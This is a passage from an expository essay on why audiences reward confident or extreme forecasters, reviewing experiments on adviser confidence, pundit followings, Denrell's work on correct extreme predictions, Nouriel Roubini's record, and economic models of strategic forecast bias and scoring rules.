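Twelve students per version is a small sample, but a second experiment with 103 people had a similar result. Participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident from one confident and one uncertain witness, and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible. Since the mistake was not about the accident, it mattered mainly as evidence of how far the confident witness's certainty could be trusted.

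Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded that listeners assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration. This account and the confidence heuristic make different predictions only when listeners can get that evidence, and Sah and colleagues designed their experiments to test that difference.

In their first experiment, 184 participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. Confident advisers claimed to be 95 percent sure on average, and unsure ones 30 percent. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers were always right and inaccurate ones always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence raised an accurate adviser's credibility rating from 3.67 to 4.00, but lowered an inaccurate adviser's from 2.84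 to 2.23.

Unlike Price and Stone's task, this one separates confidence from extremity. An adviser can be 95 percent sure that somebody's weight is ordinary, whereas being confident about whether a stock will rise means giving a probability far from 50 percent.

Participants' behavior did not quite match their ratings. Sah and colleagues also measured how much people changed their estimates after hearing the advice, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the adviser's. The average was 84 percent with an accurate adviser and 54 percent with an inaccurate one, even though participants had watched the inaccurate adviser miss five times in a row. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Participants may have still used the inaccurate adviser's estimates because the adviser had seen better pictures. The measure also counts a move away from the advice the same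 as a move toward it, so it may overstate the influence of bad advisers.

The second experiment, with 377 people, varied what participants could find out. One group was told after every photograph how far off the adviser had been, and another was not. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows what share of the distance participants moved their estimates.

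| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

All the differences except the one in the "free" row are statistically significant. Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers cautiously, giving them 3.54 for credibility, compared with 4.41 for confident advisers they knew to be accurate. But they still followed the unproven advice almost completely.

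Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Only 35 percent of participants bought feedback at least once when the adviser was confident, compared with 53 percent when the adviser was unsure. Participants who never bought any changed their estimates about twice as much for a confident adviser as for an unsure one. Among those who did buy feedback, the adviser's confidence made no difference, although people who choose to check may differ from the rest in other ways. Declining to buy may have been sensible, because feedback cost half of what participants could earn on a photograph and came only after their final answer, so it could help only with later photographs.

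Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they received feedback. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students may have paid less attention because they had no money at stake and did not have to make their own forecasts. The adviser's exaggeration was also much milder. Exaggeration is harder to notice in an adviser who adds 15 points to each forecast and is usually right than in one who claims 95 percent confidence and is wrong five times in a row. Tetlock's experts were closer to the milder case, since their 90 percent forecasts came true about 70 percent of the time.

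These effects may be larger or smaller on television. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) found that game show contestants gave relatively high weight to advice, whereas people in laboratory studies generally give it too little. According to the paper, controlled experiments may misrepresent how people take advice in public when a lot is at stake.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

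People react differently to an adviser who says "I'm not sure" than to one who says "there is a 60 percent chance". Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice and then forecast uncertain events. In nine studies, participants rated the advice. They judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favorably than confident ones, but did not rate advisers lower for giving a range, a numerical probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. In the other two studies, participants chose between two advisers and were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

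Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: participants disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". In later work on numerical estimates, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true value) usually made people at least as likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own. It made them less likely to do so in only one study.

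Price and Stone's results are compatible with this. Both of their advisers gave probabilities, and a student can accept probabilities and still prefer an adviser who says 80 percent to one who says 65 percent. So an honest forecaster who confidently states a 60 percent chance may give up little appeal by avoiding false certainty, but could still lose to a rival who says 75 percent.

Lohre (2020) proposes that people might accept numbers but dislike "not sure" because they may tolerate uncertainty that comes from the world, such as the randomness of a match, more readily than uncertainty that comes from the speaker's ignorance. This is only a hypothesis, but a numerical probability does sound more like a description of the world than "I'm not sure" does.

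Audiences also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who scored higher on "need for cognition" were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because need for cognition measures how much people enjoy thinking, not how well they catch their own mistakes.

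Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. This variation is useful to listeners, because a forecaster who is equally sure about everything gives them no way to tell which forecasts deserve more trust.

### Followers on Twitter

Smith and Wooten studied confidence outside the laboratory, using baseball predictions on Twitter. After adjusting for account age, tweeting frequency and engagement with others, they estimated that a professional pundit would have about 3.5 percent more followers if they predicted every playoff game correctly, and almost 17 percent more if they were consistently confident. For amateurs who claimed sports expertise, the estimates were 7 percent for perfect accuracy and almost 20 percent for consistent confidence.

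These numbers probably understate how much the public cares about accuracy, because a noisy measure of accuracy makes its effect look smaller than it is. Single playoff games are hard to predict, and many accounts made few predictions. The sportscaster Chris Rose, for instance, made 11, and with so few, luck alone typically moves the share correct by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Followers who had signed up over several years could not have been responding to luck in a single October. Confidence, such as a habit of writing "destroy" where others write "beat", is easier to detect from a few tweets than accuracy is.

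The followers, like the researchers, had difficulty telling forecasters apart by accuracy. Science 2.0 reports that the professionals were right 47 percent of the time and the amateurs 45 percent, both worse than a coin toss. If hardly anyone in a field shows much skill, audiences can choose forecasters by little besides style.

The amateurs' figures are good evidence that audiences would reward confidence even without editors, although a large following might also encourage people to write more boldly. Editors may prefer confident forecasters too. The professionals scored 0.480 for confidence and the amateurs 0.313, as one would expect if broadcasters pick confident people or train them to be confident.

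This study measured tone, so its result also fits with Gaertig and Simmons's. Nobody in the Twitter data was choosing between a forecast that used the word "destroy" and a well-presented forecast of 60 percent.

### Whom the business press quotes

Financial journalists appear to favor better analysts when they choose whom to quote. Rees, Sharp and Twedt (2015), in *Who's heard on the Street?*, compared stock analysts quoted in business articles with unquoted analysts who followed the same company. The quoted analysts were more likely to have characteristics that earlier research had linked to quality, and better analysts got more space. The researchers could not rule out that some of these characteristics reflect how well known an analyst is, so reporters may partly be choosing analysts they have heard of.

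Among analysts of similar quality, the press was more likely to quote those with unfavorable recommendations than those with favorable ones. This is a preference for negative views rather than for confidence, but it can still lead the press to publish extreme forecasts, because analysts have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies they cover, so a negative view stands out.

Press coverage in one year had no association with how accurate or bold an analyst's forecasts were in the next, or with how profitable the analyst's recommendations were. Reporters apparently favored neither the analysts who would do best nor those who would do worst. Being quoted still helped analysts' careers. Rees and colleagues begin with the analyst Helane Becker, who said that people in Wichita or Omaha who saw her quoted in the Wall Street Journal would think she knew the industry and might become clients.

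### Tetlock's account of the failing market

In his Knowledge at Wharton interview, Tetlock imagines a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in the next couple of years. The other describes pressures in both directions and thinks the status quo will probably continue. Tetlock considers it obvious that the producer would choose the first. But the first expert is more extreme as well as more confident, so the producer may just want a story. An expert who was certain that nothing would happen would be just as confident but probably wouldn't be booked. Tetlock's co-author Dan Gardner, in *Clear confident and wrong*, attributes the demand for confident experts to the public as well as the media.

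*Expert Political Judgment* explains why competition doesn't correct this. Tetlock calls the consumers of expert opinion "rationally ignorant", meaning that checking experts' records would take them more effort than it is worth. They judge experts by affiliation, fame or even good looks. Academics do much the same when they have to judge colleagues in distant fields quickly. People who follow a pundit for being on their side also have little wish to count the pundit's errors, and an excuse is usually available. For example, Churchill insisted that his disastrous Gallipoli campaign had almost worked, and some historians agree with him.

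The experiments support the first part of this account. Participants who had to pay for feedback mostly didn't buy it and relied on confidence instead. In the witness experiments, one exposed mistake was enough to reverse the advantage of sounding sure, but this is compatible with the account because participants didn't have to look for the mistake and had no loyalty to the witness. Whether confidence helps a forecaster depends largely on whether the audience gets prompt, visible feedback. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to hurt weather forecasters and sports handicappers, whose records are easy to check, and to help political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague, conditional and about the distant future.

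For feedback to count against overconfident forecasters, audiences have to see each forecaster's record, and the record has to be long to reveal mild exaggeration. Everyone learns the result of a baseball game within hours, yet confidence still went with more followers among sports forecasters on Twitter. The results of StockTwits tips also arrive fairly quickly, and the users with negative skill had the larger followings. On both platforms, people have to connect each outcome to a forecast they may not remember and then keep count. Participants in Sah and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, got a message after each answer showing how wrong their adviser had been.

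Poor feedback affects forecasters too. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but most people's feedback is patchy, late and biased. Police officers, for example, become more confident that they can detect lies as they gain experience. Experts who make ten-year forecasts about world politics get even less corrective feedback than police officers do.

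## How one correct extreme prediction makes a reputation

Even an audience that doesn't care how confident forecasters sound can end up listening to poor ones if it remembers who predicted the last crash but forgets their other predictions.

Imagine 100 economists who sometimes warn that a crash will come within the year. Ninety of them are careful. Crashes are hard to foresee, so each careful economist warns in only 3 percent of the years when a crash happens, and in 0.5 percent of other years. The other ten are reckless and warn in 30 percent of all years, regardless of the state of the economy. After a crash, an average of 2.7 careful economists and 3 reckless ones can say they predicted it, so more than half of those who were right are reckless, although only a tenth of all the economists are.

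If crashes happen one year in twenty, a reckless economist's warning leaves the probability of a crash at 5 percent, because it is just as likely before a calm year as before a crash. A careful economist's warning raises the probability to 24 percent, because it is six times as likely before a crash as before a calm year. But careful economists hardly ever give warnings. If the economists credited with predicting one crash keep their old habits, about 98 percent of their later warnings will come from the reckless ones, and the public will learn almost nothing from them.

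This result depends on crashes being hard to predict. If careful economists could foresee 40 percent of crashes, 36 careful economists and 3 reckless ones would correctly predict each crash, and a correct prediction would be a good reason to trust someone.

### Overreacting to a weak signal

Real forecasters base their warnings on information, but some make too much of it. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang used a formal model to argue that a correct extreme prediction may show poor judgment. As NYU Stern explains, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the available information seldom predict them, while people who rely on intuition do so more often.

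Suppose inflation follows a bell curve with an average of 3 percent and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Before each forecast, economists see a signal of the coming figure, and the signal's error also has a standard deviation of one point. The best forecast is then halfway between the signal and the long-run average. If the signal is 5 percent, a careful economist forecasts 4 percent, while one who overreacts takes the signal at face value and forecasts 5 percent.

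Suppose inflation does reach 5 percent. The overreacting economist had a 50 percent chance of forecasting 5 percent or more. The careful economist had only about a 2 percent chance, because the signal would have had to point to at least 7 percent. So the overreacting economist is far more likely to become famous for predicting high inflation. Over many forecasts, though, this economist's average squared error is twice the careful economist's, and no better than that of someone who ignores the signal and always forecasts 3 percent.

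Denrell gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists in a Wall Street Journal survey to predict high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited an intuition from visiting a California jeans producer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. One company's sales are a very noisy signal of national inflation. In the two previous survey periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

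Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments. People remembered wild predictions that proved correct, but the people who made them were on average the worst predictors. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell was a professor, the people who made wild predictions were comfortable with risk and with being nonconformist. This suggests that temperament can lead people to make extreme forecasts even when they aren't seeking television ratings, although Denrell thinks that ratings encourage such forecasts too.

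Success stories may mislead even people who know that the examples were chosen selectively. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated. Participants then bet on a new company, with a financial incentive to bet according to their real beliefs. They acknowledged that the examples were biased, but were still influenced by them when betting. An audience might likewise know that it is hearing only from people who predicted a crash, and still trust them too much.

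### The Wall Street Journal forecasts

Denrell and Fang tested the model on professionals by analyzing economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. According to a review on Daily Speculations, an investing site, they counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20 percent above or below the economists' average prediction. For these outcomes, they calculated how often each economist's forecast had also been more than 20 percent from the average.

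Economists who scored higher on this measure tended to have larger average errors across all their forecasts, with a correlation of 0.53. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the other experts. The most accurate economists were those whose forecasts were closest to conventional wisdom.

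The review on Daily Speculations makes two main objections. The first is that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, a serious limitation, especially because the United States had no recession in those years. An economist who expected a crash would have been marked wrong for that period without getting any credit for being right in 2008.

The reviewer's second objection is to the measure of extreme forecasts, which the reviewer had never seen despite long experience with forecasting research. The reviewer thinks the measure naturally produces a correlation with error. This is partly right, because economists who often disagree with the consensus will have both more extreme successes and more misses. But the correlation isn't automatic. A perfect forecaster would predict every extreme outcome and have no error, so if the economists with the most extreme successes had really had foresight,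 the correlation would have been negative.

A bigger problem with the measure is that "extreme" outcomes could be ordinary. Short-term American interest rates were close to 1 percent for part of this period. If the average prediction was 1 percent, an actual rate of 1.25 percent counted as extreme. The study is therefore better evidence about economists who disagree with the consensus than about people who predict crashes.

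Warwick Business School describes the worst forecasters as well known and the best as little known, but the survey results don't directly measure fame. They cover only what the economists predicted and how far off they were.

Rudolf Hauser, another contributor to Daily Speculations, points out that someone might have predicted the 2008 collapse for good reasons but too early. Their forecasts would have been wrong for several years, and an investor who followed them would have earned less in those years but avoided the collapse. Hauser is right that such a forecaster could be worth listening to, but to recognize one, the audience has to judge the reasoning, which is harder than checking whether a crash happened.

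### The forecaster's dilemma

The public often evaluates forecasts only after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) give examples of the resulting headlines, including "He told us so" in the Guardian in 2009. They argue that this habit rewards forecasters who always predict calamity and discredits skillful ones.

It can also get careful forecasters into trouble. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An appeals court acquitted the scientists, and Italy's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2015.

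Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 5 percent every year. An honest forecaster says 5 percent each year and an alarmist says 90 percent. Over all years, the honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 and the alarmist 0.77. In disaster years alone, the honest forecaster scores 0.9025 and the alarmist 0.01.

The Brier score is proper when it covers every year, but it stops being proper if disaster years count for more. Suppose they count *w* times as much as other years. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and states *p* has an expected penalty of

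$$wq(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is smallest when

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

If *w* is 1, the best forecast is *q*, the forecaster's true belief. If disaster years count ten times as much as other years, a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 5 percent should say about 34 percent. As *w* increases, the best forecast approaches 100 percent, and it is exactly 100 percent if only disaster years count.

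Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the same effect for forecasts of a quantity. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One-third of the variance was predictable and the rest was noise. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome and forecast that. An uninformed forecaster always forecast zero. An extremist knew the predictable part too, but added 2.5 to every forecast.

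| Forecaster | Average miss, all outcomes | Average miss, highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's average error is almost four times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist does best on the outcomes people are most likely to remember.

This reversal doesn't happen when outcomes are predictable enough, because the perfect forecaster then predicts the extreme outcomes too. Denrell makes a similar distinction between trading stocks and running the 100 meters at the Olympics. Runners need skill even to qualify, so a lucky outsider won't win. Trading results vary much more for reasons unrelated to skill.

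### Scoring forecasts of disasters fairly

Someone who cares mostly about disasters can still score forecasts fairly by choosing the questions in advance and scoring them every year, whether or not a disaster happens. For a single yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be a crash this year, this means using the ordinary Brier score for all years.

Weighted scoring rules extend this to quantities. A forecaster might give a 20 percent chance that the economy will shrink by more than 1 percent, a 5 percent chance that it will shrink by more than 3 percent, and so on. Each of these probabilities can have its own Brier score. A weighted rule adds the scores together and gives more weight to the questions about large falls. One such rule, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, is

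$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the outcome will be *z* or lower, and *y* is the actual outcome. The term **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 if the outcome was *z* or lower and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*(*z*) depends on the threshold *z*, not on the actual outcome, so the rule remains proper. Anyone who always gives a high probability to a large fall will get a bad score every time the economy grows.

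When Lerch and colleagues scored their three forecasters' probabilities this way, with all the weight on the range of the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the perfect forecaster again did best with 0.018, followed by the uninformed forecaster with 0.019 and the extremist with 0.575. The first two scores are close because so much of each outcome was noise that even the perfect forecaster could rarely foresee an extreme one.

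Weighted scoring needs probabilities, and Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt it to single-number forecasts. In some of their simulations, it was also no better at detecting which of two forecasts was correct than an ordinary logarithmic score, which gives no special weight to extremes, and sometimes it was much worse. Ordinary outcomes also contain evidence about who understands the process, and there are many more of them.

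### Nouriel Roubini before and after 2008

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. *The Man Who Saw It Coming* (Gomstyn, 2008) describes a speech he gave to economists at the International Monetary Fund in 2006. He predicted a severe American recession set off by a housing slump, the downfall of subprime mortgage lenders, and trouble for the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The IMF adviser who had invited him recalled that most of the audience thought this was "out in the left field". In November 2008, Roubini said the recession would last 18 to 24 months, far longer than usual, and it lasted 18.

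This was more impressive than just predicting a crash, because Roubini also described how it would happen. But he had given warnings before. Crossing Wall Street's *Roubini’s Real Track Record* quotes a column by Charles Gasparino, which says Roubini predicted in 2004 that foreign lenders would cut back on American debt, causing "financial trainwrecks" within a couple of years. The lenders didn't cut back. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist who had known Roubini since graduate school, told Gomstyn that Roubini had "called the recession repeatedly for many years". Roubini denied being a "permabear", someone who always predicts downturns.

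The economist Anirvan Banerji, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Nouriel Roubini in TNR*, pointed out that postwar recessions had occurred about every five years on average. Anyone who predicts one every year will eventually be right.

Roubini's later record is mixed. In 2009 he said it was "highly likely" that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would fall to 600 or below, according to The Reformed Broker's *Roubini and Faber Out-Doom Each Other*. The index never closed below 676. Kiplinger's *Dr. Doom Lightens Up* reports that in April 2009 he said the rally that began in March would not last, though he was neutral on whether stocks would reach new lows. Stocks rose for most of the next decade.

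In June 2022, Roubini wrote that the coming crash in stocks "could be closer to 50%" (Fortune, 2022). That September, he told Bloomberg that he expected a "long and ugly" recession that would start at the end of 2022 and could last all of 2023 (*"Dr. Doom" Roubini Expects a 'Long, Ugly' Recession and Stocks Sinking 40%*, 2022). The United States had no recession in 2023, and the S&P 500 rose by about 24 percent that year. Most of Wall Street had also expected a recession (Ma, *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini is actually upbeat about the economy*, 2024), so Roubini's forecast was extreme mainly in how severe he thought the recession would be.

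He also changed his mind, unlike someone who always predicts disaster. He softened his forecast in September 2023. In August 2024, after a fall in stock prices made investors nervous, he said the data didn't suggest a hard landing anytime soon, and no recession followed.

This list can't replace an accuracy score, because critics choose Roubini's misses just as admirers choose his successes, and nobody can score a statement that stocks "could" fall by 40 percent. Still, someone who sold their stocks because of his 2009 or 2022 warnings would probably have missed large gains.

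Nouriel Roubini's reputation has outlasted these misses. His website introduces him with the 2006 warning, under the heading "What Nouriel got right". Fortune was still using the nickname "Dr. Doom" in July 2026, in *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini says we're headed for universal basic income* (Ma, 2026), an article about his forecasts on AI and work.

### Counting the other predictions

A correct prediction of a crash is much more informative when the audience also knows what the forecaster said in calm years. This table shows how many of the 100 imaginary economists would have various records, assuming each year's warning is independent of the others.

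| Record | Careful economists | Reckless economists | Reckless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Predicted one crash | 2.7 | 3 | 53% |
| Predicted two crashes out of two | 0.08 | 0.9 | 92% |
| Predicted one crash, no false alarms in five calm years | 2.6 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Predicted one crash, no false alarms in 19 calm years | 2.5 | 0.003 | 0.1% |

If we ignore the calm years, a second correct prediction makes it even more likely that the economist is reckless. This agrees with Denrell's remark that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. But Denrell goes too far in saying that such predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". In this example, an economist who predicted one crash and gave no false alarms in five calm years is probably careful, and one who gave none in 19 calm years is almost certainly careful.

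Real warnings are not independent, because an economist who believes there is a housing bubble will probably say so every year until it bursts. Three early warnings about the same bubble may therefore reflect one mistake about timing rather than three separate mistakes. The economist can show uncertainty about timing by giving probabilities for different periods, such as 10 percent for a crash this year and 40 percent for one within five years. If the crash then comes in the fourth year, the earlier forecasts count little against the economist.

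Another fair test is to count how many of all a forecaster's warnings came true. Lerch and colleagues explain that grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said avoids the problems of grouping them by what happened. A good forecaster's warnings may still usually be wrong. In the example, the careful economists' warnings are worth taking seriously, even though about three in four are false alarms.

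## Why a forecaster may publish a number that differs from belief

The careful and reckless economists in the previous section all published what they believed. Real economists know that one correct extreme prediction can make a reputation, so some may adjust their forecasts to improve their chances of making such a prediction. Since about 1990, economists and statisticians have used mathematical models to work out when this would benefit a forecaster.

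### A prize shared by those who are right

The average of business economists' forecasts is public and more accurate than almost any individual forecast. An economist who wanted only to be accurate could copy it, yet many regularly depart from it. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, suggest that they do so because part of their job is to get publicity for their employers.

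An economist with an unusual forecast could gain a lot from being right and lose little from being wrong. Business Week used to print a profile and photograph of the economist whose forecast had been most accurate the year before. The newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators held an annual dinner for its winner. Newspapers covering Lawrence Meyer's 1996 nomination to the Federal Reserve Board noted that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's best forecast. Reporters had little reason to name the worst forecasters, who might then have stopped taking part in surveys.

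In the model, all the economists agree on the chance *f*(*x*) of each outcome *x*, and they know how many of them, *n*(*x*), are predicting it. Those who name the right outcome share publicity worth *P*. An economist who predicts *x* expects to earn

$$w^* - s(\mu - x)^2 + bP\,\frac{f(x)}{n(x)}.$$

Here *w*\* is the expected base pay and *μ* is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The employer gives accuracy weight *s* and publicity weight *b*. The middle term is the cost of predicting something other than *μ*, and the last term is the expected share of the publicity.

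Suppose ten economists agree that the chances of slow growth, normal growth and a boom are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. They care only about publicity, a prize worth 1 that is split equally among those who forecast correctly. If all ten forecast normal growth, each has a 0.6 chance of winning a tenth of the prize, so each expects 0.06. An economist who switches to forecasting a boom has only a 0.2 chance of being right but wouldn't have to share the prize, so the expected prize rises to 0.2.

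Others have the same reason to switch, until two say "slow", six say "normal" and two say "boom". Each forecaster now expects 0.1. One who moved from "normal" to "boom" would share with two others and expect 0.067, and one who moved from "boom" to "normal" would expect 0.086, so nobody moves. Four of the ten are publishing an outcome they think has only a one in five chance.

An outsider would see three camps, although all ten economists hold the same opinion. The outsider could still learn from the forecasts, because their split of 20, 60 and 20 percent matches the true chances. Laster and colleagues prove that the two match whenever forecasters care only about publicity. The average forecast is still "normal", because the pessimistic and optimistic forecasts cancel out.

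Paying the economists for accuracy moves their forecasts back toward the middle. If predicting slow growth or a boom costs an average of 0.05 in lost pay, one economist predicts slow growth, one predicts a boom, and eight predict "normal". If it costs more than 0.14, all ten predict "normal". When employers differ, the economists with the most to gain from publicity make the most unusual forecasts.

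The model leaves out honest disagreement, which also spreads forecasts apart. Laster and colleagues accept that some disagreement is inevitable and note that economists who already disagree have less need to make their forecasts differ on purpose. The model also covers only one round of forecasts, so it can't explain why the same person would publish a pessimistic forecast every year.

Under the "Rolodex hypothesis", a forecaster may publish an extreme view to get attention, whether or not it comes true. Journalists and business people who want a range of views know which permanent optimist or pessimist to call. Following individual forecasters over time could help distinguish this motive from competing for a forecasting prize. Someone competing for the prize might predict a boom one year and a slump the next, while someone who wants to keep getting calls has to remain consistently optimistic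 or pessimistic.

### Reputation and contests

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen developed two theories for forecasters who also have private information. In one, forecasters want a reputation for being well informed, and in the other, they want to win a contest. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two theories in a single model.

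In the inflation example from the previous section, the long-run average was 3 percent, the forecaster's private signal was 5 percent, and the best forecast was 4 percent.

| What the economist wants | Forecast after a signal of 5 percent |
|---|---|
| The smallest error | 4.0 percent |
| To seem well informed, when the audience assumes honesty | 3.5 percent |
| To win a contest against many rivals | 4.24 percent |

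Suppose the audience assumes that forecasts are honest. When it hears "4 percent", it infers that the economist's signal was 5 percent. Later it will compare that signal with actual inflation to judge how good the economist's information was. But the economist expects inflation of 4 percent, and so expects a signal of 5 percent to look a point too high. The economist expects to look better informed if the audience thinks the signal was 4 percent. An honest economist with that signal would forecast 3.5 percent, so this economist publishes 3.5 percent.

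An audience may realize that economists move their forecasts toward the average, and correct for it. Each economist then has a reason to move even closer to the average, and the audience can no longer believe any precise number. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, economists can credibly tell the audience only whether their signal was above or below average. So concern for reputation makes forecasts less informative, but it pulls the published numbers toward the average only if the audience is somewhat naive or the economists also have other motives.

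In a contest where the closest forecasters share the prize, the honest forecast of 4 percent has the best chance of being right. A slightly higher forecast is almost as likely to be right, and a winner who made it would share the prize with noticeably fewer people, because most rivals forecast closer to 3 percent. With many contestants, the model gives a forecast of 4.24 percent. Unlike the pull toward the average, this exaggeration persists even when everybody understands it.

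Exaggeration can help the public by making the average forecast more accurate. Suppose inflation turns out to be 5 percent, and many economists have independent signals that average 5 percent. Their honest forecasts would average only 4 percent, because each economist gives half the weight to the same long-run average. Contest forecasts would average 4.24 percent, which is closer. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, cite a general result of this kind for simple averages, but note that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually do better and can use honest forecasts.

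Forecasters have reason to be cautious when the audience judges each of them against the outcome, and to exaggerate when it rewards only the best. When both incentives are present, they cancel out only if they are exactly balanced. Both also depend on some public information. Without it, forecasters have no consensus to stay close to or depart from, so honesty is best under either incentive.

A desire for a good reputation can push forecasts toward the average or away from it, depending partly on whether forecasters know how good their own information is. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume in their reputation theory that they don't. If they do, those with good information should rely on it more, so their honest forecasts will tend to be further from the average. Others can then imitate them by making extreme forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues explain that this imitation can outweigh the pull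 toward the average when the public already has firm expectations.

None of this makes forecasters as a group too optimistic or too pessimistic. That happens only if someone rewards forecasts that lean in one direction, as when a stock analyst's employer hopes to win business from the companies the analyst covers. When Marinovic and colleagues add such a reward to their model, every forecast shifts in the same direction.

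### Following whoever spoke first

In these theories, everyone forecasts at the same time, but people who forecast in turn may copy one another. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information.

Their argument assumes that able managers tend to see the same evidence, while poor managers see unrelated noise. Two managers who agree therefore look more able than two who disagree. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) sums up the appeal of imitation as "share the blame". A manager may even copy an investment he expects to lose money.

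*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) found that herding doesn't require this assumption. Suppose the public gives a boom a 55 percent chance, and each economist's private evidence is right 60 percent of the time. Alice speaks first and predicts a boom. Her prediction reveals that her evidence was favorable, which raises the chance of a boom to 65 percent. Bob's evidence is unfavorable, so his estimate falls back to 55 percent.

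Bob still thinks a boom is more likely than not, so he will probably look better informed if people believe his evidence was favorable. So he predicts a boom too, as he would have whatever his evidence was. Listeners learn nothing from his prediction, and the next economist is in the same position. "Boom" is Bob's best guess in this example, but a row of identical predictions makes the case for a boom look much stronger than it is.

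Herding doesn't always make forecasts moderate. If an influential person speaks first and takes an extreme position, the others may gather there.

### Competing with probabilities

The models so far involve a single number or a choice between outcomes. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who state probabilities. They care partly about a proper score, which rewards honesty, and partly about beating a rival. In this model, a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 100 percent.

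Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which Carla thinks an event has an 80 percent chance and her rival Dan thinks it has a 90 percent chance. If both are honest, Carla gets the better score only when the event doesn't happen, and she gives that a 20 percent chance. If she says 91 percent instead, she beats Dan whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80 percent. Her expected Brier score gets only slightly worse, from 0.160 to 0.172.

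Dan now has a reason to say 92 percent. If he and his rival could see each other's forecasts and cared only about winning, they would keep raising them until both said 100 percent. Real forecasters usually have to guess what their rivals will say, and those who also care about their scores will stop sooner.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this exaggeration can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. A reader who knows how competitive the forecasters are can correct for it and recover good probabilities, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value will be misled. Some of the overconfidence in published forecasts could therefore be deliberate, though probably little of the overconfidence in Tetlock's private survey was.

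Competition with one rival makes forecasts more confident, but not necessarily more alarming. Someone who privately gives a crash a 5 percent chance would be tempted to say 2 percent, because that forecast gets the better score unless the crash happens.

Having many rivals can reverse this. Suppose thirty contestants all believe that the chance of a crash is 5 percent, but all say 0 percent in the hope of winning. If they split the prize or draw lots for it, each expects a thirtieth of it, or 3.3 percent. A contestant who says 10 percent instead will win alone if there is a crash, which has a 5 percent chance. Once more than twenty contestants say 0 percent, each would do better by breaking from the group, as the economist did by switching to "boom".

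### Tournaments that pay only the top places

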